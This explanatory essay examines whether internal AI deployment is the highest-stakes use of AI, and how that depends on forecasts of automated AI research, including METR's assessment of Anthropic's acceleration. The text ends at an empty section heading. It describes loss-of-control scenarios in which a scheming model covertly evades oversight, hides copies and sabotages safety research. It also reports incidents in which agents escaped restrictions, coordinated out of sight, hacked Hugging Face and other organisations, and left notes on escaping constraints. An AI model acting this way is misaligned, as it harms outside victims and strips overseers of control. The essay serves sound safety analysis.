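# How the risk case for internal AI deployment depends on forecasts of automated AI research

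## What internal deployment is and why it is said to carry the highest stakes

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI model for real work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They use their own models to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Lawmakers have written most rules on frontier AI with outside customers in mind, but some researchers now argue that internal use is more dangerous.

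Researchers disagree over what counts as internal deployment. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes a model that does safety-critical work in-house but is also available to customers. They count any model that performs what they call privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's own research, development or infrastructure. This broader definition better suits an argument about the speed of research, because a model keeps helping its developer's researchers after its public release.

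### From training to release

A developer trains a large model on text and other data, trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, tests it, and then offers it to customers through a chat product or a programming interface. Staff can begin using the model at almost any point in this process. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, widely "during the later stages of its development".

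Companies can use a model internally long before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before outsiders could use it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared, the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT. Stix and colleagues, who collected these cases, admit that the public evidence is thin, and both cases are now old. A more recent case comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, whose training had ended in July, in August–September and in September–October.

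Some AI systems are only ever used inside the company that built them. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a tool that writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook code. In 2024 the start-up Safe Superintelligence announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will keep everything it builds before then in-house. They expect other developers to move in the same direction, because a model that can do the work of scarce and expensive AI researchers may be worth more in-house than on sale, and because keeping the best model private stops rivals from using it or learning from it.

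According to Charnock and colleagues, companies use models internally for AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research, and maintaining the systems that all of this runs on. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new versions of Codex.

Internal models often work under looser restrictions than public ones. Developers commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals make a model less useful for research. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that an internal research system may read the company's private code, write to its experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. It may also change from week to week, since no customer depends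 on a stable version. Outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose about it, without the user reports, press coverage and independent tests that a public model receives. Much of the literature on internal safeguards is therefore inference, and Stix and colleagues call their own account speculative.

### Degrees of automation, and two measures of speed

Automated AI research means AI systems doing AI research and engineering, and it comes in degrees. At the lowest degree, the model assists a researcher, who asks for a piece of code or an interpretation of some results and decides what to do next. At the middle degree, the model carries a task from plan to result while a person sets the goal and supervises. At the highest degree, the model works without people. Stix and colleagues describe a similar progression, from light professional use through work support to the "virtual worker",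 and at its top they imagine AI systems replacing whole teams and eventually most of the organisation.

AI research could accelerate substantially before it is fully automated. METR (2026) criticised the risk report Anthropic published in February 2026 for overlooking this possibility.

Productivity gains are easy to confuse with acceleration. A productivity gain is how much more work one researcher gets done with AI help. Acceleration is how much faster model capabilities improve than they did over a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. A developer could accelerate without any productivity gain by buying far more chips, or have a large productivity gain and accelerate only a little.

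Even the productivity gain is hard to infer from the most visible numbers. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. The main reason, which METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) points out, is that coding is only part of a researcher's job. If coding takes half of the working week and AI makes it ten times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of a week, which is a gain of about 1.8 times. Research progress speeds up by even less, because researchers also have to wait for experiments, which are limited by computing power. At Anthropic, users of the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were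 improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the staff estimates very little weight, partly because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

### The highest-stakes claim

The highest-stakes claim is that internal deployment carries greater expected harm than public release. It runs as a chain:

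1. Internal models speed up AI research.
2. Faster research yields better internal models, which speed up research again.
3. The developer pulls ahead of everyone else.
4. Errors or abuses at that point are large and hard to reverse.

Few authors make the whole argument without hedging. Stix and colleagues write that the risks of internal deployment could "potentially" exceed those of the systems companies have released so far, depending on how well a company governs its internal use. Kwon and Casper argue more modestly that internal deployment lies "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its models in-house determines which public models exist later, and when. That holds even if research speeds up only slightly. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes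 that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, and that outsiders find it hard to judge that pace because most of the research happens inside the companies.

The rival view places most of the harm after release, because most users, including most of those who would misuse a model, get access then. A developer's staff are fewer and known to their employer. Kwon and Casper trace this assumption to the product regulation that AI law grew out of, and they think it leaves a blind spot.

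### The loop in Apollo Research's report

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers and evade safety tests, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. The paper centres on a self-reinforcing loop. A company trains an AI system that can do part of the work of AI research, then uses it alongside human researchers to develop a more capable system. The new system replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats. With each cycle, the AI systems do more of the work and people do less, until people may no longer take part at all. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" once no people are involved.

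Stix and colleagues give a numerical example of one round of AI speeding up AI research. They use an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency, the improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same performance with less computing power, triples each year. If an internal system raised the yearly factor from three to nine, efficiency would grow by a factor of 9^t over *t* years instead of 3^t. A year's worth of progress at the old rate would then take half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3.

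Stix and colleagues describe a rise from threefold to ninefold yearly improvement as tripling the rate of progress, which is misleading. Improvement of this kind compounds, so a ninefold gain equals two years of threefold gains, and progress is twice as fast. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold gain each year. The calculation also leaves out the feedback loop, since it includes only one jump in speed, after which progress stays twice as fast. For research to keep accelerating, each new system has to raise the speed again, although the easier improvements may already be gone. Stix and colleagues expect such repeated jumps and think they could lead to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, but their calculation uses a constant rate and so cannot show this.

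The loop matters for safety partly because it leaves less time to test each generation of systems before it starts work on the next. A company in a race has a strong incentive to install a better system as soon as it exists. Stix and colleagues base two scenarios on this dynamic.

One is loss of control, in which people no longer control an AI system and its effects. It starts with misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what its developer intended, and scheming, where the system pursues those goals covertly. In their example, a company gives a capable system the broad mission of improving AI research. The system cuts the cost of training by a factor of three, and the impressed developers grant it more resources and freedom. It then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change its objective. Each time it succeeds by covertly getting around one of these obstacles,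 the success reinforces the evasion, and acquiring resources and avoiding oversight become habits. By now it has access to the training pipeline and the monitoring software. It could hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research or shape its successors, and by the time anyone noticed, the developers might be unable to regain control.

This scenario depends mainly on the system being misaligned. Apollo Research's later *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) addresses the same danger, and applies only to a highly capable system that its developer uses for AI research and that is misaligned and inclined to scheme. Developers already use AI for research, and capability is rising, but the inclination to scheme is an assumption. Experimenters have seen clumsy scheming in controlled settings, and Apollo argues that it should be taken seriously in real use because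 a competent schemer would be hard to spot. That is a good reason to look for scheming, but it gives little evidence of how likely scheming is.

In the other scenario, people use an obedient AI system for their own ends, so no misalignment is needed. Stix and colleagues rely on what other writers call a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone make AI progress ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Outsiders have so far judged a company's progress partly by its hardware purchases, and this kind of explosion would require none. The company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions and outcompete human firms in almost any industry, faster than regulators could respond. In the extreme case, an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the newest model could use it to seize political power. They would need very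 few people to cooperate, whereas a conventional coup needs many, any of whom may refuse or talk.

In 2026, Anthropic invited METR in and gave it access to the company's data and staff, though METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The episode shows that outside detection is possible when the developer cooperates, but the scenario involves a developer, or a faction within one, that does not.

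### The three forecasts under the chain

How much of this risk case to believe depends on three forecasts. The first is timing, or how soon AI could greatly speed up AI research, given as a date or as probabilities over a range of dates. The second is takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. It could last months or decades, depending on whether faster research leads to further speedups. The third is internal lead, or how far a developer's best internal model is ahead of what the public or a rival can use. Forecasters can state it in months or as a difference in what the models can do.

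These three things don't always occur together. AI could take over most research work early and still improve slowly afterwards, if the remaining problems are hard or computing power runs short. Several developers could speed up together, which would put them all far ahead of the public but not of each other. A developer can also have a lead without any feedback loop, as OpenAI did during the six months when it had GPT-4 and its customers did not.

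## Which harms of internal use depend on fast automation and which do not

Some harms from internal models don't depend on any forecast, because today's models can already cause them. Others become serious only if AI systems take over much of AI research, or if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. Someone who doubts that AI research will soon speed up can therefore set aside only part of the risk case.

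*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of 20 people from universities, companies, civil society and government, divides the risks into two kinds. Some come from automating research. When AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, do most of the work, people lose track of how the company builds and tests its next model. Other risks come from rapid gains in capability, which governments may not notice in time. A stolen model also becomes more dangerous if it can keep improving in the thief's hands.

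On Clymer and colleagues' definition, AI has automated most of a company's research once giving up AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of the software engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff numbers, a company crosses this threshold when AI more than doubles its output, because giving up AI would then lose more than half of that output. This could happen while people still choose every experiment.

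The threshold for rapid gains is much higher. Agents cross it if, within about a year, they could improve enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with a handful of people of ordinary technical skill and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. Clymer and colleagues call the mechanisms behind such gains speculative and say AI may never cross this threshold.

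Some harms can occur before either threshold is reached. An agent can break into someone else's computers during a test without doing any research for its developer, and a thief can copy a model even when progress is slow. The harms of internal use therefore fall into three groups: those that can occur at any speed of progress, those that grow with the share of research that AI does, and those that require a large internal lead.

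| Harm | What makes it grow | What remains if AI's share of research stops rising |
|---|---|---|
| Agents acting outside their permitted scope | Exists at any speed; grows with the models' abilities and the number of agents running | All of it |
| Theft of model weights | Exists at any speed; the internal lead sets how much a thief gains | A thief still gets a model without its safeguards |
| Misuse by insiders | Exists at any speed; the internal lead sets how far an insider's tools exceed everyone else's | Some staff still have unrestricted models |
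| A flawed model shaping its successor | AI's share of research; a fast takeoff also leaves less time to catch the flaw | Flaws in the data and code that models already produce under human direction |
| More output than people can review | AI's share of research | Today's gaps in review, with time to close them |
| Concentration of power | A large internal lead over rivals and governments | Ordinary commercial advantage |
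| A society surprised by capabilities it has not seen | A large internal lead that the developer keeps quiet | Surprises of some months, as with GPT-4 |

### Harms that exist at any speed

A company that runs more agents, or more capable ones, gives them more chances to exceed their permissions, even if research does not speed up. In 2026 several developers reported that their agents had done this.

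On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had made news in May by disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. During a test on a public contest for training a small language model efficiently, it found a better training method. It was told to report the result only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and posted the method on a public code site. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other contestants had already used the method in record-setting entries. In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions.

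Outsiders suffered almost no harm, and the contest arguably benefited. OpenAI wrote new tests based on these failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no further serious evasion. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the event at least ten weeks after it happened, and outsiders had no way of knowing about it until then.

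The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, did more damage. In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got online, shared findings on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for answers.

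About 700 agents took part, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, and they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November. Most of the work came from a research model that OpenAI (2026) said in July it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, played a smaller part and copied some private test data to a public page.

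Hugging Face's early assessment, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July, was that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many already had the answer they needed and kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. OpenAI says its monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, while California's complaint alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

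The trouble started well before July. OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unintended internet access to 26 May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs in between. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Outside that week, the public relies mainly on accounts from OpenAI and the affected organisations.

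OpenAI then began searching its records for similar cases, and by early October had alerted more than 100 organisations, as Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported. Most of the known effects are modest:

- The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised test edits that readers never saw. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) adds that the agents sent Wikimedia's sites millions of queries, which may have caused an outage in May.
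- Agents uploaded 53 images that ChatGPT users had supplied to outside hosting sites, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. OpenAI could not trace the users to tell them.
- Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had entered the national health data portal without authorisation in June, Sözcü also reports. This may be the most sensitive target on the list.

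California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. The count reveals little about how severe the incidents were, and IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI maintains the Hugging Face incident is still the worst so far.

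After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations, the earliest in April. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm.

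In the worst of the three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model stole its credentials and used them to go further in. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had reached the same conclusion and carried on. Anthropic managed to contact two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a fourth case in September.

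Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer that ran ten times as many such tests under the same conditions would expect about sixty bad runs. Automation makes the problem larger by adding runs, even if the models' behaviour doesn't change. The rate shouldn't carry over to ordinary research, however, because Anthropic had asked the models in these tests to break into something.

### How far the incidents support the highest-stakes claim

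The incidents show that unreleased models can already harm people who have never used them, even without automated research or a large internal lead. A law that takes effect only when a company releases a model would have applied too late for all of these incidents.

The incidents fall well short of showing that internal deployment is the most dangerous use of AI. The known damage consists of some stolen data and credentials, some clean-up work and possibly one outage. The claim also requires a comparison with released models, and the incidents provide no information about what those models did in the same months. Most of the incidents happened in testing or training, not in real work for the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards that they apply to public models, to measure what the models could do without them. Better isolation and closer monitoring would prevent much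 of this, and would be a far smaller sacrifice than giving up internal use.

At Hugging Face the agents obtained administrator-level access in several clusters and used it to look for test answers. Their narrow aim limited the damage at least as much as any defence did. An agent or person with the same access and a more harmful aim could have done far more damage, which is why OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". But the agents were easy to notice. They caused an outage on 4 July by overloading OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face caught them within days. They did not behave like the patient schemer that Apollo Research's loss-of-control scenario requires, which hides its goals from its developer.

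The companies also disagree about the cause. OpenAI partly blames misalignment, since training had rewarded cheating and agents picked up goals from one another. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure, because its models believed what the company had told them about their surroundings. If Anthropic is right, careful engineering removes most of the risk at any level of capability. If OpenAI's diagnosis applies more widely, the risk rises with capability, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. Opus 4.7's decision to continue fits OpenAI's diagnosis better than Anthropic's.

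None of these cases involved a thief or a malicious employee. For theft and insider misuse, Transformer relies on scenarios in which an employee passes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a foreign government, or strips out the safety filters and uses the model for a large cyberattack. Both are possible with any strong model, but how much they matter depends on how far the internal model is ahead of public ones. If the public can already use something nearly as good, the thief mostly gains freedom from safeguards, whereas stealing a model that is far ahead also gives the thief that lead.

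### Harms that grow with the share of research that AI does

Giving agents more of the research means giving them more access. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (RAND, October 2026), Sarma, Steratore and colleagues observe that research agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. An outside attacker who took over one of these agents could subtly influence the development of future systems without recruiting an employee. Agents already have this access, but it matters more as they do more of the work that shapes the next model.

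According to Clymer and colleagues, a flawed model can affect its successor in three main ways. It can write training data that carries dangerous knowledge or goals into the new model. It can falsify the results of safety experiments or put errors into the code. If a company uses it to judge another model's behaviour, it can fail to report what it sees. Transformer suggests that even a model with no hidden plan might weaken oversight one small step at a time, because it is trying too hard to follow its instructions and oversight gets in the way.

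Whether such a flaw lasts depends on the checks. If people have an even chance of catching it in each generation, and the checks are independent, the flaw has a one in eight chance of surviving three generations, so a long chain of successors gives people more chances to find it. The danger is that the model could weaken the checks. If it writes the tests, interprets the results and judges its successor, the chance of catching the flaw falls with every task that people hand over, and the checks are no longer independent.

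The evidence for this harm is thin. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the July breach, and that the training reinforced the cheating. The flaw grew unnoticed while the company was building the model, but people, not an earlier model, had designed the training. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for its own future versions, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Leaving notes is much less than changing a successor's training. Sarma and colleagues state that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

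The other, more mundane harm in this group is that agents produce more than people can check. Suppose a colleague needs one hour to review an engineer's code for the day. If the engineer's output rises eightfold, as code output per engineer has at Anthropic since 2024, the review takes eight hours. The company then has to move people from writing to reviewing, review less carefully, or let AI do the reviewing. Using AI is the obvious solution and often a good one, but it works only as far as the company can trust the reviewing model. Clymer and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without compelling grounds for trusting those systems.

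Review already lags in places. One OpenAI team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the security incident of 5 July didn't understand what that meant. IANS reports that the company's search for other cases covers roughly 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI expects the work to take months. More encouragingly, Anthropic found all three of its cases within about a day once it began looking, though its April break-in had gone unnoticed until July. Its problem was less a shortage of reviewers than that nobody had looked. A slightly biased experiment is harder to spot than a break-in because it doesn't leave clear traces, and a reviewer may have no correct result to compare it with.

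If AI's share of research rises slowly, companies can learn to review agents' work while people still do much of it themselves. If the share rises quickly, they have to trust the agents before they have had that practice, and a fast takeoff would leave them even less time to get it.

### Harms that need a large internal lead

Concentration of power requires one developer to have AI that nobody else can match. An obedient model and a malicious executive are not enough for the seizure of power that Stix and colleagues describe, because rivals, the public and the government can detect and resist the attempt if they have comparable models. A lead of a few months at today's pace might bring a company more customers, but it is very unlikely to bring control of a state. The danger becomes real if the gap in ability grows very wide, and how wide it could get depends mostly on the speed of takeoff.

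Clymer and colleagues mention concentration of power only briefly, but in doing so they raise a conflict between safeguards. They recommend that developers protect their models against theft, even by highly capable attackers, but grant that the spread of AI can reduce the concentration of power and strengthen defences against misuse. Strong security therefore reduces the harm from theft while preserving the lead on which concentration of power depends. They favour security because they think that once models can improve rapidly to catastrophic abilities, caution should take priority until society has shown that it can withstand an attack.

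The remaining harm, which Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag, is that capabilities change faster than safety measures and public institutions can adapt. When they wrote in 2025, the government AI institutes of the United States and Britain tested models only before public release and had no way to track internal ones. A company could develop several generations of models internally while officials were still preparing for the last one they had seen.

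Companies can also fall behind. OpenAI had designed its tests for models that work for shorter periods, so they missed the failures of its long-running model. Hugging Face first encountered the July agents when they attacked it, and said the intrusion was different from anything it had handled before. It still detected and stopped them, largely with AI of its own, which suggests the gap between attacker and defender was small. OpenAI expected many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

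A developer's long lead does not always harm outsiders. Clymer and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the damage depends on the time between a developer telling governments about a dangerous capability and malicious actors getting it. A developer that is a year ahead can give the authorities up to a year to prepare, but only if it tells them at once. How much warning outsiders get therefore depends on disclosure as much as on the lead, and companies and lawmakers can change disclosure practices whether or not forecasts of fast automation prove right.

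## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Until late 2026, most of what outsiders knew about the pace of research inside frontier developers came from the developers themselves. METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason.

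METR describes its access to Anthropic as unprecedented. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who quotes the assessment at length, Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, staff polls, its spending on running agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the internal systems or the unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic turned down a few requests for data.

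In return, Anthropic could remove non-public information before publication, and it cut heavily from a report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Outsiders can examine the test scores themselves but must trust METR for most of the rest.

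### Test scores that rise twice as fast

The published evidence is mainly a chart by METR, which plots the scores of Anthropic's models by date, including three that the company had not released. The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine a model's results on many tests into one number. METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports the same METR finding as Anthropic having made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

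Three ranges accompany these results, and they describe different kinds of uncertainty:

- **1.5 to 2.8** is the 95% confidence interval around 1.9. It reflects the scatter in the scores, given the method METR chose.
- **1.1 to 2.9** is the spread of answers that METR got when it analysed the benchmarks in other ways.
- **1.3 to 3** is a judgement. After weighing all the evidence, including what Anthropic removed, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to either end.

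An acceleration of 1.1 would be hard to notice, so the choice of method matters a great deal. However, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version of the analysis gave an acceleration of around two.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez summarises, thinks the chart could partly reflect the size of Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one unusually large model adds a single jump of 10 points. Scores then rise by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the usual amount, but by 15 again the next year because the underlying pace has not changed. Allowing for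 such a jump, Ord gets an acceleration of about 1.4. dprkay also allows for a jump but gets 1.63, so the two critics agree that progress sped up but differ over how much.

METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses for training did not start growing faster. That does not fully answer Ord, because a company can add computing power at a steady rate and still put an unusually large share of it into one model. The newer unreleased models are a better answer, because their scores kept rising along the steeper line, which a single jump at Mythos would not produce. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone can be explained by such a jump, with no change of pace. Outsiders cannot test the unreleased models, so the strongest public argument against Ord depends on scores that only Anthropic can reproduce.

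Another objection is that Anthropic's acceleration is the ratio of its recent pace to its earlier one, so a slow start makes the ratio larger. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or because its models were less closely tuned to the tests. It also lists unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its own estimate may be too high. Epoch AI's index, which covers the best public models from all developers, has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024.

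The difference matters for the risk case because a company whose research has truly sped up may leave its rivals behind, while one that is catching up only draws level with them by the end of the year. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but according to Rodriguez the check convinced him.

The index is also a limited measure of ability. Its tasks, such as coding problems, have answers that are easy to check, and METR does not know whether messier work has sped up as much. The set of tests also changes. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* cites a note in which Anthropic says it based the score for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches. With fewer tests, each one has more influence on the score.

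These limits could also hide progress. METR observes that AI's mathematics scores are not rising much faster than before, even though AI systems have begun to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November report on tests of public models for METR, adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

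The published scores support an acceleration of 1.4 to 1.6 about as well as one of 1.9. The case for a full doubling depends on the evidence that Anthropic removed. In METR's defence, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, says the scores were never its main reason, only the part it could publish. METR's conclusion deserves some extra weight because its team had not expected a large acceleration and changed its mind after seeing the data. But the team still disagreed internally, and outsiders can't tell whether the hidden evidence would persuade a sceptic.

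### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. It reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. Training compute was not growing faster. A burst of hiring, a large new dataset or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that METR did not think any of them could explain why it has lasted. The timing also supports the estimate. Scores began to climb faster in October 2025, at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours unaided.

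METR got some idea of how AI helps from interviews. One researcher described finding promising directions only because staff can now give Claude ten ideas at once and see which work. The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, which METR considers very uncertain.

If the share is additive, AI supplies 80% of the extra speed. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra speed is 0.9, so AI adds 0.72 and other causes add 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. With Ord's figure of 1.4, AI would add only about 0.3, which would still be a large effect for a technology that researchers had been using for serious work for about a year.

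The 80% applies to the present, not to the whole year since October 2025. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, supports this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying it interviewed the people who made the key advances and confirmed that the AI models of the time gave them little help. Anthropic adds that this is the evidence it can least back up in public. If the account is right, people were responsible for the year's most striking gain, and AI's contribution has grown since.

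AI mostly assists researchers today. Researchers told METR that Claude speeds up their work but does not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without them, though they see early signs of such contributions in several parts of the process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing what to work on. These findings describe 2026 models, and Claude's weakness at choosing what to work on could shrink quickly.

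### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic published several estimates of its acceleration in the months before METR's assessment:

| Source | Acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 | Models up to 15 July |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | As Mowshowitz reports it |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 | Fewer of the newest unreleased models |
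| METR's assessment, November 2026 | About 1.9 | Newer unreleased models included |

For August, METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close to two the figure was. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy attaches commitments to a doubling of its pace, and according to Rodriguez, the company has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed that line.

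The estimates in the table cover different models and come from documents with different purposes, so they don't show a steady climb from 1.5 to 1.9. METR explains that its figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it includes data from newer models. Outsiders would need scores for models that Anthropic has not released to reproduce any of these estimates. McCandlish has promised the company's own analysis of its research speed, including where it stands against its policy.

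### Measures of the work itself

Test scores show how fast models improve. Other measures estimate how much of the research AI does, or how much faster people work with it.

The most direct measure is Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is hard to dispute, but the exact number is shaky because Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share of tasks may also differ from the share of value, because companies tend to hand over the work that is easiest to specify and check. The first quarter of the tasks may therefore contain much less than a quarter of the difficulty.

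Anthropic also tests how well a model could substitute for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by Zvi, lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, so a gap of a few points may be weak evidence of which model is more useful in the lab, though the jump to Model 2 is larger.

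Outsiders know less about other developers, because METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind gets a much smaller speedup from AI, since its models are worse at coding and at long agent tasks. But DeepMind's staff may be using Anthropic's models. If so, a company's research speed would depend partly on which models it can buy.

#### What employees report

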